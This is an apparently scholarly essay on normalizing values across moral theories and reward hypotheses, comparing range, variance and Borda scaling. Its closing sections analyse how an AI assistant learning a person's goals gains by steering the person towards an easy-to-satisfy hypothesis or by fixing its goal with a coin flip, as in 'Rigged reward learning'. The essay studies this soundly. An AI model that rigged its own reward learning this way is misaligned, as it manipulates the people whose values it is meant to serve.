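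Variance scaling reduces this imbalance, but whether it lets Sophie lie depends on how common extreme options are. If the absolutist view forbids half of all options, the gap between forbidden and permitted options is two standard deviations, and 1% credence gives it a weight of 0.02. The utilitarian side has a weight of 0.99 × 4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of utilitarian value over all options, measured in lives. Sophie may lie only if σ is below about 198 lives. If the options at the two extremes together make up more than about 4 parts in 10¹⁶ of the option set, they alone raise σ above this threshold. The example counts strongly against range scaling, but it supports variance scaling only if we also assume that such extremes are rare enough.

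### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also try to prove that one scale gives theories equal say. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, and multiplying any theory's values by 0.1, 0.01 and so on brings it close to such a theory. They therefore measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally.

With n options, a theory is a point (u₁, …, uₙ) in n-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories form the line of points (a, a, …, a). The result depends on how one measures distance.

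- Euclidean distance is √(Σ (uᵢ − a)²). It is smallest when a is the mean, where it equals √n times the standard deviation.
- Adding up the separate differences gives Σ abs(uᵢ − a). This is smallest when a is the median, where it equals n times the mean absolute deviation from the median.
- Taking only the largest difference gives max abs(uᵢ − a). This is smallest when a is halfway between the best and worst values, where it equals half the range.

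For hypothesis 1 in the four-plan example, the distances are 10.77, 16 and 7. The first, the Euclidean distance, is twice the standard deviation of 5.39, because √4 = 2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state that Euclidean distance equals the standard deviation, but the formula in their proof omits the division by n, so the distance is larger by a factor of √n. Their conclusion still holds because this factor is the same for every theory about the same options, so setting all the Euclidean distances equal gives variance scaling. Doing the same with the other two distances gives median-deviation scaling and range scaling, respectively.

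Choosing a scale therefore means choosing a distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour the Euclidean distance because it treats every direction in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct. These three distances belong to an infinite family, and each member yields a scale. The argument rules out max-mean and mean-min, but it doesn't settle which of the family's scales to use.

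### Voting power

Their other argument draws on election theory, where a voter's power is the chance of casting the deciding vote when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. The analogue for a theory is the effect of a tiny increase in credence in it.

Let S be the combined score that all the other theories give to each option. Moving a small share p of credence to theory T changes the score to (1 − p)S + pT. If T values option A above option B, this changes the choice from B to A only when B was ahead by less than about p·(T(A) − T(B)). For small p, the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to the gap between A and B under T. A theory with a gap of 6 between two options is twice as likely to decide between them as one with a gap of 3. Summed over all pairs, theories have equal chances of being decisive exactly when they have the same mean absolute difference.

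But deciding whether someone gets a pinprick matters less than deciding whether a million people die. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the expected improvement, by the theory's own measure, from a small increase in credence. This multiplies the chance of being decisive by the size of the gap, so each pair contributes the gap squared. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so this gives variance scaling. They conclude that variance scaling is the best of the statistical scales because it follows from what they consider the most natural forms of both arguments.

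The proof is somewhat circular. Comparing improvements under different theories requires an exchange rate, and the proof uses the one given by the scale being tested. It shows that variance scaling is the only scale that is fair by its own standard, which is weaker than showing that it is fair.

The proof also assumes complete ignorance about how other theories value the options, so that every pair of options is equally likely to be nearly tied. Real theories agree about a lot. Almost all of them rank ten billion lives of agony as terrible, so a single theory's weight rarely matters for preventing that outcome. Variance scaling still counts such an option in full when measuring a theory's spread, which leaves the theory with less weight where theories disagree. The same would happen to an assistant whose reward hypotheses all rate burning down the person's house as a disaster but differ on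 how bad it would be.

### One decision or all of them

Each of these scales needs an option set. Narrow scaling, which Lockhart proposed, uses only the options available in the present decision. Broad scaling uses a single scale for every decision the person might face.

Narrow scaling would avoid Sophie's problem. She has only two options at the door, so each theory puts a gap of 1 between those options, and her 99% credence in utilitarianism decides the choice. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical method can produce cyclic advice. Their example has three theories, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

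| Option | Theory R (0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, narrow scaling gives each theory's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The pairwise choices then form a cycle, in which B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. A range scale fixed once over all three options gives A 0.45, B 0.50 and C 0.55, so every pairwise choice follows the order C, B, A.

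Narrow scaling also erases differences in stakes between decisions. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow scale makes the two theories' stakes equal in every decision. For both reasons, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad scaling. They would equalize the expected variance over all the option sets a person might face, using the probabilities the person would assign before any evidence, which they call the fundamental prior. If they used the person's current probabilities instead, each new piece of information would change the exchange rate between theories.

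*Moral Uncertainty* appeared in the same year and shares two authors with that paper, but it tentatively prefers narrow scaling. Using a broad scale requires knowing where an option falls among all conceivable options, and MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone does. They also think the complaint about stakes loses its force if theories have no true exchange rate, since there is then no fact about which theory has more at stake. They admit that losing a third option can change how their method ranks two others, but they don't think this is fatal. They cite work arguing that a person with such cyclic preferences can't be exploited through a series of losing trades. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this defence fails if the person looks even a little way ahead.

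For an AI agent, a natural intermediate option set is all the deterministic policies the agent could follow. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong's account of earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, uses this set. Because a policy covers every decision the agent may ever face, the scale stays fixed throughout, and no one has to list all conceivable options. One may still need to decide how much weight to give each policy.

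### Duplicated options and irrelevant details

Variance scaling depends on how one counts the options, as an example from MacAskill and colleagues shows. Theory 1 gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and theory 2 gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so they are already on a common variance scale. If the last option can be carried out in two ways that differ in nothing relevant to either theory, counting them separately raises the variance to 59.2 under theory 1 and to 66.2 under theory 2. Rescaling then lowers the weight of theory 2 relative to theory 1 by between 5 and 6 per cent. The range stays at 18 under both theories.

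MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. If the original option made up a quarter of the option set, its two versions make up an eighth each, and the variance stays at 54. Range scaling cannot handle theories that have no best or worst option, but sizes also let variance scaling handle many of them, provided that extreme values are rare enough.

Gustafsson argues that this only partly solves the problem. Splitting an option divides its size, but a decision may also gain a real duplicate, a further option with the same value under every theory. The two together have a larger prior probability than the original had alone, so the weighted variance within that decision can still change. He also repeats an objection from Pivato's review of *Moral Uncertainty* (2022), that the book gives no independent reason for its assignment of sizes. He finds it implausible that what a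 conscientious person should do today depends on probabilities they held before they had any evidence.

Armstrong compares five of the six scales by three formal properties: whether reversing all of a theory's preferences leaves its unit unchanged, whether duplicating options has no effect, and whether the scale merges situations that differ only in ways irrelevant to every hypothesis.

| Scale | Same unit when preferences are reversed | Unaffected by duplicated options | Merges indistinguishable situations |
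|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

The last column matters most for an agent that makes observations before acting. Suppose an assistant will find itself at home or at the office, each with probability 1/2, and has two options in each place. Under hypothesis 1 only the choice at home affects the reward, and under hypothesis 2 only the choice at the office does. In each case, the two options are worth 0 and 1. If all policies count equally, the value of a random policy has a variance of (1/2)² × 1/4 = 1/16 under either hypothesis.

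Suppose the assistant can also see, at the office only, whether a memo is in red or blue ink. The colour doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, but there are now more policies, because the assistant could act differently for each colour. The variance under hypothesis 2 falls to 2 × (1/4)² × 1/4 = 1/32, since a random policy may choose well for one colour and badly for the other. Variance scaling then gives hypothesis 2 about 1.41 times as much weight relative to hypothesis 1 as before. With a hundred equally likely shades of ink, the factor would be 10. Range scaling is unaffected, because the ink doesn't change the highest or lowest expected reward a policy can get.

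Giving policies different sizes helps only if the sizes already reflect that ink is irrelevant, for example by giving no weight to policies that respond to it. Armstrong considers this failure a serious worry because it prevents a designer from leaving irrelevant variables out of a model. He is surprised that the crudest scale does best, and admits that the collaboration found no scale better than the others in every way. He preferred max-mean, which measures how much more an agent can achieve than it would by acting at random.

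### Options nobody would choose

Copies of an option don't affect range scaling, but new extremes can affect it greatly. Suppose the four-plan example also includes a plan v, worth −3 under hypothesis 1 and −17 under hypothesis 2. Nobody would choose v, but it widens the range of hypothesis 2 from 6 to 20. Plans w and z tie without v, but with it w beats z by 0.49 to −0.21. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* worries that someone could rig the result this way, by including impossible outcomes that one theory rates as wonderful or terrible and the other as neutral.

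Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If a person's preferences are the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one thing to another, we have to judge that strength by comparing both with other alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens study relative utilitarianism, the rule that scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and ranks social outcomes by the sum. Kenneth Arrow had required, among other conditions, that society's ranking of two outcomes depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the strength of preferences matter, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

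Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule more briefly from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society prefers one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody objects. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add the axiom that society is indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on the 0-to-1 scale and everyone else is indifferent. If one person gains an amount g and the other loses g, then w₁g − w₂g = 0, so the weights w₁ and w₂ are equal.

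This proof also uses the 0-to-1 scale to measure whose preference is stronger. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is an ethical judgement, which treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not. Börgers and Choo (2017) try to avoid assuming such a measure. They place axioms on how a social planner would trade one person's chance of getting their favourite outcome, instead of their least favourite, against another person's chance of the same. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies these axioms. The trade-offs are still defined by each person's best and worst outcomes, so the extremes keep their special role.

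Equality between people is a reason to accept this, since each person has an equal claim to count. An assistant with several hypotheses about one person has no such reason, because hypotheses have no claim to equal treatment. At most one of them describes the person, and if some goals matter more to people than others, equal ranges misrepresent how much is at stake.

### What to use instead of the extremes

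In the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that range scaling lets remote counterfactuals determine behaviour. How an assistant weighs two ordinary errands could depend on the value each hypothesis assigns to the worst thing the assistant could do. Christiano suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory. For theories under which money matters little, one could instead use a small share of everything the agent owns.

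Armstrong replies that range scaling concerns the expected results of policies the agent could follow, not every imaginable outcome. He adds that the value of a dollar reflects only a theory's local properties, so two nearly identical theories could get very different weights. Christiano answers that most decisions are local too, but then finds a flaw in his own proposal. If each extra dollar spent on a theory's aims does less good than the last, spending less on the theory raises the value of its next dollar. That lowers the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less on it, until the theory gets nothing. Christiano still thinks the method is reasonable for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

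Mean-based scales replace one or both extremes with the results of random choice. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several scales by asking what an agent would give up to gain control. Range scaling corresponds to taking control from an enemy who wants the worst result, and max-mean scaling to taking it from someone who chooses at random. Mean absolute difference corresponds to swapping the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared values.

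However, choosing at random is hard to define. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong asks whether an agent that types random letters should count as choosing option A twice as often as an option with a longer name. Random policies also include many that would not be recommended under any hypothesis. Armstrong therefore proposes a different baseline, which picks a hypothesis according to its probability and follows the best policy for it. The scale divides each hypothesis by the difference between its best attainable value and its expected value under this baseline, so duplicated options make no difference.

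The new baseline gives extra weight to hypotheses that are already probable. Suppose R₁ has probability 0.9 and R₂ has probability 0.1, and each gives 1 to its own best policy and 0 to the other's. The baseline is worth 0.9 under R₁ and 0.1 under R₂, so the scale divides R₁ by 0.1 and R₂ by 0.9. Multiplying by the probabilities again gives weights of 9 and 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1, although R₁ is only nine times as probable. Armstrong noticed that this counts the probabilities twice but found no repair that kept the weights continuous.

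Scales also differ in how much computation they need. Another commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that an agent often can't search all its policies for the best and worst, whereas it can estimate a variance from a sample. But a sample can miss rare extremes, and in Sophie's case those extremes determined the variance.

### Rescaling while learning

Gustafsson's main criticism concerns people who expect to learn more. Suppose someone gives theories T₁ and T₂ probability 1/2 each and is about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. The choices available afterwards depend on which theory the argument supports.

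| After reading | Option | Value under T₁ | Value under T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ at 0.6 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ at 0.6 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ at 0.6 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ at 0.6 | Down | 4 | 4 |

With two options in each decision, narrow range scaling and narrow variance scaling both follow the more probable theory, so they recommend going up whichever theory the argument supports. If T₁ is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument supports it, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The figures for T₂ are the same. The person therefore follows a plan that is worse under both theories than always going down, and can know this in advance without comparing the theories' units.

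Scaling over whole plans, as seen from the start, avoids the mistake. T₁ and T₂ then have equal ranges, and always going down scores highest. Gustafsson objects that the best choice then depends on options the person can no longer reach, and that nothing makes the starting point special. The second objection is weaker for an assistant, since its designers have to fix its objective at some point before it starts work.

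But fixing the scale in advance also has a drawback, which a commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post raised. Suppose the universe is probably small, but has a 1% chance of being large enough to raise the stakes for total utilitarianism from 1 to 1,000. The stakes for average utilitarianism are 1 in both cases. Total utilitarianism has expected stakes of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99, so a scale fixed in advance divides its values by 10.99. After scaling, total utilitarianism has about 91 times as much at stake as average utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be large, and about a tenth as much if it turns out to be small. Learning the size of the universe therefore gives one theory almost all the influence.

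This may suit someone who thinks the stakes differ between the two universes, but it won't suit someone who wanted equal say. In reply, Armstrong tentatively suggested computing a separate scale for each possible size of the universe. That restores equal influence whatever the agent discovers, but the same kind of rescaling led Gustafsson's reader to accept 3.4 when 4 was available.

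## Rank-based scales: the Borda rule

Range and variance scaling both start from numbers, but some moral theories only rank actions. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it makes sense to ask which of these two gaps is larger. Someone who gives Kant's theory any credence can't calculate an action's expected value across theories, because Kant's theory assigns no numbers to average.

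Voters also submit rankings, and methods for combining them are much older. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda published his in 1781. With m candidates, each voter gives m points to their first choice, m − 1 to their second, and so on (Maskin, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, 2024). In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed using the same method for moral theories that only rank options, treating each theory as a voter and weighting its points by the credence it is given.

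### Scoring by rank

Under a theory T, the Borda score of option A is the number of options that T ranks below A minus the number it ranks above A. The credence-weighted score adds these up:

S(A) = Σ_T p(T) · (number below A under T − number above A under T)

The rule recommends the option with the highest S. Tied options count neither for nor against each other, so the scores under any theory sum to zero. With three options, a strict ranking gives 2, 0 and −2, while a ranking with two options tied at the top gives 1, 1 and −2. If the scores counted only the options ranked below, the points would total three for the strict ranking and two for the tied one, so a theory would lose influence merely by having ties.

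In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a judge is confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. A retrial would also end in his acquittal, but later and with much less risk of a riot.

| Theory and credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (0.35) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Common-sense morality (0.34) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
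| Deontology (0.31) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Credence-weighted score | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

The Borda rule selects a retrial. Two simpler rules, following the theory with the most credence and choosing the option most likely to be permissible, both select conviction. A retrial is almost as likely to be right as conviction (34% against 35%), and the judge is certain that it is at least second best, but the simpler rules ignore everything below first place.

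### Pairwise contests

Most voting theorists would start with the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, who compared candidates two at a time. A Condorcet method elects any candidate who beats each of the others by a majority. It also gives the right answer in the judge's case, since the retrial beats conviction by 0.65 to 0.35 and acquittal by 0.69 to 0.31. When the majorities form a cycle, the method needs a further rule. The Simpson–Kramer method, for example, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

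MacAskill and colleagues require that raising one's credence in a theory, while the other credences keep their proportions, never makes the result worse according to that theory. They reject all Condorcet methods for violating this requirement. In their counterexample, a military commander choosing among four plans, A to D, divides her credence among five moral views and then hears new arguments for the fifth.

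| View | Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| T₂ | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| T₃ | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| T₄ | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| T₅ | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The next table gives each plan's worst pairwise defeat and its Borda score, in sixteenths before the change and twentieths after it.

| Plan | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda score before | Borda score after |
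|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 6 | −6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 4 | −10 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

When the commander becomes more confident in T₅, the Simpson–Kramer method switches from D to B, even though T₅ ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method has this fault. The Borda rule switches from A, which T₅ ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. Scoring rules such as Borda, which give fixed points for each place in a ranking, cannot have this fault, because extra credence in a theory always raises the scores of the options it ranks higher relative to those it ranks lower.

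This is a good reason for an assistant to avoid Condorcet methods too, since it constantly revises its probabilities. But the Borda rule has other problems with learning. With two options it follows the more probable side, as narrow range and variance scaling do, so it makes the same mistake in Gustafsson's example. It is also notoriously open to strategic ranking, a problem MacAskill and colleagues set aside because a theory, unlike a voter, can't misreport its ranking.

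### Copies and their sizes

The Borda rule counts options, so its result depends on which options are listed. MacAskill and colleagues describe a runaway train that will kill five people unless a bystander flicks a switch, which kills one person on another track, or pushes a large man in front of the train. The bystander has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, pushing the man second and doing nothing last. The bystander also has 30% credence in each of two Kantian theories. The simple one ranks doing nothing first and the other two options equal, while the more sophisticated one ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

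| How the options are counted | Do nothing | Flick the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Flicking left and flicking right listed separately | 0.60 | 0.50 each | −1.60 |
| Listed separately, but sharing one option's size | 0.13 | 0.17 each | −0.30 |

Flicking the switch wins when it counts as one option, but no longer wins when it is split into flicking left and flicking right. MacAskill and colleagues again respond by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If the three original options each have size 1/3 and the two ways of flicking get 1/6 each, flicking wins as before. Sizes also let the rule handle infinitely many options, because the total size stays finite.

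Splitting an option now changes nothing, but the sizes still matter. If pushing the man has size s, flicking beats doing nothing by 0.7s − 0.2, so it wins only when s is above 2/7. Flicking therefore wins if all three options have size 1/3, but loses to doing nothing if pushing has size 1/4. The choice between flicking and doing nothing depends on the size assigned to pushing, which loses either way, and nothing about the train or the theories determines what that size should be.

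Sizes also don't fully correct for copies that are slightly worse than the original. In the four-plan example, hypothesis 1 ranks the plans w, x, y, z and hypothesis 2 ranks them in reverse, so at even odds all four tie at zero. Suppose we add six versions of w that each waste a little more money, so both hypotheses rank them just below w. Nobody would choose them, but w now wins whenever hypothesis 1 has a probability above 1/4, instead of above 1/2. If w and its six copies share the original size of w equally, the threshold rises only to 3/7.

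Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, treats both problems, copies and options that everyone ranks below some other option, as severe faults of the Borda rule. Nehring's alternative, the Pluri-Borda rule, uses the voters' preferences to weight the comparison options, so options that few voters rank first get little weight. In the four-plan example, only w and z are ranked first, so the wasteful copies would get no weight and the four original plans would tie again. For an assistant, the weights would then depend on its probabilities, so an action that changed the probabilities would also change the scale.

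### What a ranking leaves out

Another case from MacAskill and colleagues shows that the Borda rule loses information when theories assign numerical values to options. Two theories each have a credence of one half.

| Option | Value under T₁ | Value under T₂ | Average after range scaling | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |

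B is nearly as good as the best option under both theories, but the Borda rule gives it the same score as A and C. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the rule only for theories that rank options without assigning them numbers, and use variance scaling for the rest. An assistant's reward hypotheses normally assign numbers, which is a strong reason not to use ranks for them. The case for ranks is better when the hypotheses come from people's comparisons, and standard preference training for language models combines those comparisons much as a Borda count would.

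Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the Borda rule is arbitrary even for theories that only rank options. In an election, we might hope that the gap between a voter's first and second choices is roughly as large as the gap between the second and third, so that counting places approximates strength of preference. A moral theory that only ranks options has no strengths to approximate, so Tarsney asks why the option third from last should earn exactly twice as much as the one second from last. The rule makes sense only if the ranking reflects underlying numerical values.

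Maskin argues that if an outsider knows how someone ranks x, y and z but not how much they value each, and has no prior information that distinguishes the three, the expected gap in value between x and y is larger if z lies between them than if it doesn't. For any three values r > t > s, if z is in the middle, x and y have the values r and s, and the gap is r − s. If x is first and y second, the gap is only r − t. Since the outsider can't tell the options apart in advance, both assignments of the same three values are equally likely, so the gap is still larger on average when z is in the middle.

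This partly answers Tarsney's question. The gap from first to third is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it is twice their average. But, as Maskin notes, the outsider can't say which of the two smaller gaps is larger, and the Borda rule's even spacing treats them as equal. The argument also confirms Tarsney's diagnosis, because it is about estimating hidden values. It doesn't help with Kant if his theory has no hidden values, and an assistant that already has the values doesn't need to estimate them.

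The argument also explains why copies cause trouble. An outsider who knows that six plans are wasteful versions of w can tell the options apart, so the inference no longer holds. The Borda rule still counts the six plans between w and x under hypothesis 1 as evidence that w is far better than x.

Tarsney himself suggests combining theories in stages, first averaging those that share a scale, then treating the result as a single theory when combining it with those that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues also object to this method, because an option can win as a result of a theory that ranks it first losing credence. Suppose T₁, with credence 4/9, ranks A above B above C. T₂, with credence 2/9, gives them 20, 10 and 0, and T₃, with credence 3/9, gives them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. Averaging T₂ and T₃ puts C first, and their joint credence of 5/9 outweighs T₁'s, so C wins. If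 the credence in T₂ drops to zero, T₁ has 4/7 and T₃ has 3/7, so A wins.

### The axioms behind the rule

H. P. Young gave the best-known derivation of the Borda rule in 1974. Its central axiom, consistency, requires that an option that comes first in each of several separate populations also come first when they vote together. Young showed a year later that only scoring rules satisfy consistency and treat all voters equally and all options equally. Of these, only the Borda rule also satisfies cancellation, which requires a tie between all options whenever every pair of them is evenly matched.

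With three options, the last step is to show that the points are evenly spaced. Suppose first, second and third place earn a₁, a₂ and a₃ points, and half the voters rank the options A, B, C while the other half rank them C, B, A. The voters split evenly on every pair, so cancellation requires A and B to tie. That gives 2a₂ = a₁ + a₃, so the points are evenly spaced.

Someone might prefer B here as the safe choice, since it is never worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this resembles risk aversion, and that someone who is risk-neutral when values are available should also be risk-neutral when they aren't. But a risk-neutral person is indifferent between B and an even gamble on A or C only if B lies halfway between the best and the worst. In the table of values above, B lies nine tenths of the way from worst to best, so a risk-neutral person chooses it. Their reply therefore depends on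 the even spacing that cancellation was supposed to justify.

Under Arrow's condition, society's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person orders those two. No rule can meet this condition together with a few other mild ones, and Maskin, like Dhillon and Mertens, weakens it. Suppose that 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y third, and 55% rank them y, x, z. The average Borda scores are 0.9 for x and 0.2 for y. If the 45% now move z to the bottom, y rises to 1.1 and overtakes x, although nobody has changed their order of x and y. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal, but Maskin thinks it is reasonable, because z's place in the middle was evidence that those voters preferred x to y by a wide margin. He proposes that society's ranking of two options may also depend on how many options each person places between them.

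Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies this weaker condition and five others. The rule must also accept any set of rankings, treat voters alike and treat options alike. Raising an option in someone's ranking must never hurt it, and must break a tie in its favour. If separate groups all reach the same strict order, the top option in that order must also win when the groups are combined.

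The weaker condition alone does not imply the Borda rule. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that meet it, treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, never penalize a candidate for rising and respect unanimous preferences, yet are far from Borda's. This suggests that Maskin's proof depends heavily on the condition on combining groups. Gendler also shows that the weaker condition and equal treatment are enough to imply a Borda rule when a finite number of voters may choose only among the three rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y.

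None of these axioms protects against copies. Maskin's condition explicitly lets the number of options in between affect the result, so anyone who accepts it needs an independent reason to think the list of options is fair.

### Equal variance by construction

With n options, a strict ranking always produces the scores n − 1, n − 3, and so on down to −(n − 1). Every hypothesis has these same numbers in some order, so strict Borda scores already share a variance of (n² − 1)/3, which is 5 for four options. They also match across hypotheses on each of the six measures of spread compared earlier, including range. The six scales disagreed only because hypotheses space their options differently, and ranking removes those differences. In the four-plan example, the values under hypothesis 2 (−3, −1, 1 and 3) are exactly its Borda scores. Under hypothesis 1, w leads x by 10 points out of a range of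 14, and ranking reduces this to 2 out of 6.

Under every strict hypothesis, the top-ranked plan also scores n − 1. So an assistant that can still choose any plan on the list can attain the same maximum value whichever hypothesis ends up counting, as with range scaling.

Ties lower the variance of the scores. If one theory ranks A and B equal, above C and D, which are also equal, the scores are 2, 2, −2 and −2, with a variance of 4. MacAskill and colleagues propose multiplying them by √(5/4) to restore a variance of 5, which can change which option wins. If a second, equally probable theory ranks the options D, C, B, A, then B and D tie with an expected score of 0.5 before the correction, and B wins by 0.62 to 0.38 after it.

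Tarsney objects that a ranking has no variance, so correcting for variance means treating a theory that only ranks options as if it assigned them numbers. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the corrected scores serve only to give each theory its share of influence, and don't represent how much better one option is than another on that theory.

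## Calculation: does any fixed scale remove the gain from steering?

Range scaling and strict Borda scores give every hypothesis the same top score, but variance scaling doesn't guarantee this. Armstrong and colleagues don't apply their value formula to these scales. Doing so takes only a little arithmetic and shows that equal top scores remove one reason to steer but leave another.

### Zero points

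Suppose a normalization replaces each reward function Rᵢ with aᵢRᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. The constants then add a separate term to the value formula:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σᵢ P(Rᵢ | h) · aᵢRᵢ(h) + Σᵢ bᵢ · Qᵢ(π)

Here Qᵢ(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · P(Rᵢ | h) is the expected final probability of hypothesis i if the assistant follows policy π. If no policy can change these expected probabilities, the last term is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* assumes that the probabilities never change, so it treats added constants as harmless and only multipliers as a problem. An assistant that can steer can change Qᵢ(π), so it gains by making the hypothesis with the larger constant more probable.

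Most of the scales from moral uncertainty, including variance scaling, fix only the unit and leave the zero point to convention. In the four-plan example, variance scaling gives the assistant a different incentive to steer under each convention for the zero point.

| Zero point, with variance 1 | Best value under hypothesis 1 | Best value under hypothesis 2 | Steering pays towards |
|---|---|---|---|
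| Mean of the four plans | 1.67 | 1.34 | Hypothesis 1, by 0.33 |
| Worst plan | 2.60 | 2.68 | Hypothesis 2, by 0.08 |
| Best plan | 0 | 0 | Neither |

All three rows use the same units and represent the same preferences, but moving the zero point from the mean to the worst plan reverses the direction of steering. Putting the best plan at zero makes the assistant indifferent between the hypotheses, whatever the unit.

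Range scaling has the same effect because it happens to give every best plan a value of 1. Equal ranges alone don't remove the gain. If each hypothesis has a range of 1 and a mean of zero, the best values are 0.64 and 0.50, and the assistant gains 0.14 by steering towards hypothesis 1.

### The four plans on three scales

With the usual zero points, the plans have the following scores.

| Plan | Range, H1 | Range, H2 | Variance, H1 | Variance, H2 | Borda, H1 | Borda, H2 |
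|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | −1.34 | 3 | −3 |
| x | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.45 | 1 | −1 |
| y | 0.14 | 0.67 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −1 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 | −0.93 | 1.34 | −3 | 3 |

With the original numbers, the assistant gains 6 by bringing about hypothesis 1 instead of hypothesis 2. Variance scaling leaves a gain of 0.33 because w stands out further from the other plans under hypothesis 1 than z does under hypothesis 2. Range scaling and the Borda rule reduce the gain to zero.

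The Borda result depends on no plans tying for first place. Suppose hypothesis 2 ranks y and z equal first. Each then has two plans below it and none above, so the top score falls from 3 to 2, and the assistant gains 1 by steering towards hypothesis 1. MacAskill and colleagues' correction for ties raises the top score only to 2.11. A person who likes two plans equally is easier to satisfy, but the assistant scores less for satisfying them. Subtracting each hypothesis's top score from all its scores would remove this gain, because the gain again comes from the zero point.

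### Settling an undecided person

So far we have compared a person who has settled on hypothesis 1 with a person who has settled on hypothesis 2. The assistant may instead start with a person who could still settle on either. If each hypothesis has probability 1/2 and the assistant has to choose a plan now, it can expect at most 0.5 on the range scale, by following either w or z. Once the person has settled on a hypothesis, it can get 1. The assistant therefore gains 0.5 by getting the person to settle, and the gain is the same for either hypothesis.

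*Rigged reward learning* shows this gain in a graph for any two reward functions. The horizontal axis is the probability q that R₁ is the correct one. The curve B(q) shows the highest reward the agent can expect if it learns nothing more, and a straight line joins the two ends of the curve. If the agent immediately learned which function is correct, without losing any reward, it would move to one end of the curve, and its expected reward before learning would be the height of the line at q. The gap between the line and the curve is therefore the value of learning which function is correct. In the four-plan example on the range scale, plan w has expected reward q, plan z has 1 − q, and x and y are never better than both. The curve is therefore a V that falls from 1 at each end to 0.5 in the middle, and the line is level at 1.

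The same gap rewards an agent for picking the goal at random. In an example from *Rigged reward learning*, a domestic robot is waiting for someone who will arrive in an hour and is equally likely to set its switch to tidying or to cooking. If the robot sets the switch now by flipping a coin, it gets an extra hour of work. Scaling the two jobs to have equal best values wouldn't remove this gain, because the robot benefits from starting early whichever job it gets. The coin flip also leaves each goal's average probability at 1/2, so the learning process stays unriggable. *Reward function learning the learning process* says unriggable processes have almost all the properties one would want, but they still allow this coin flip.

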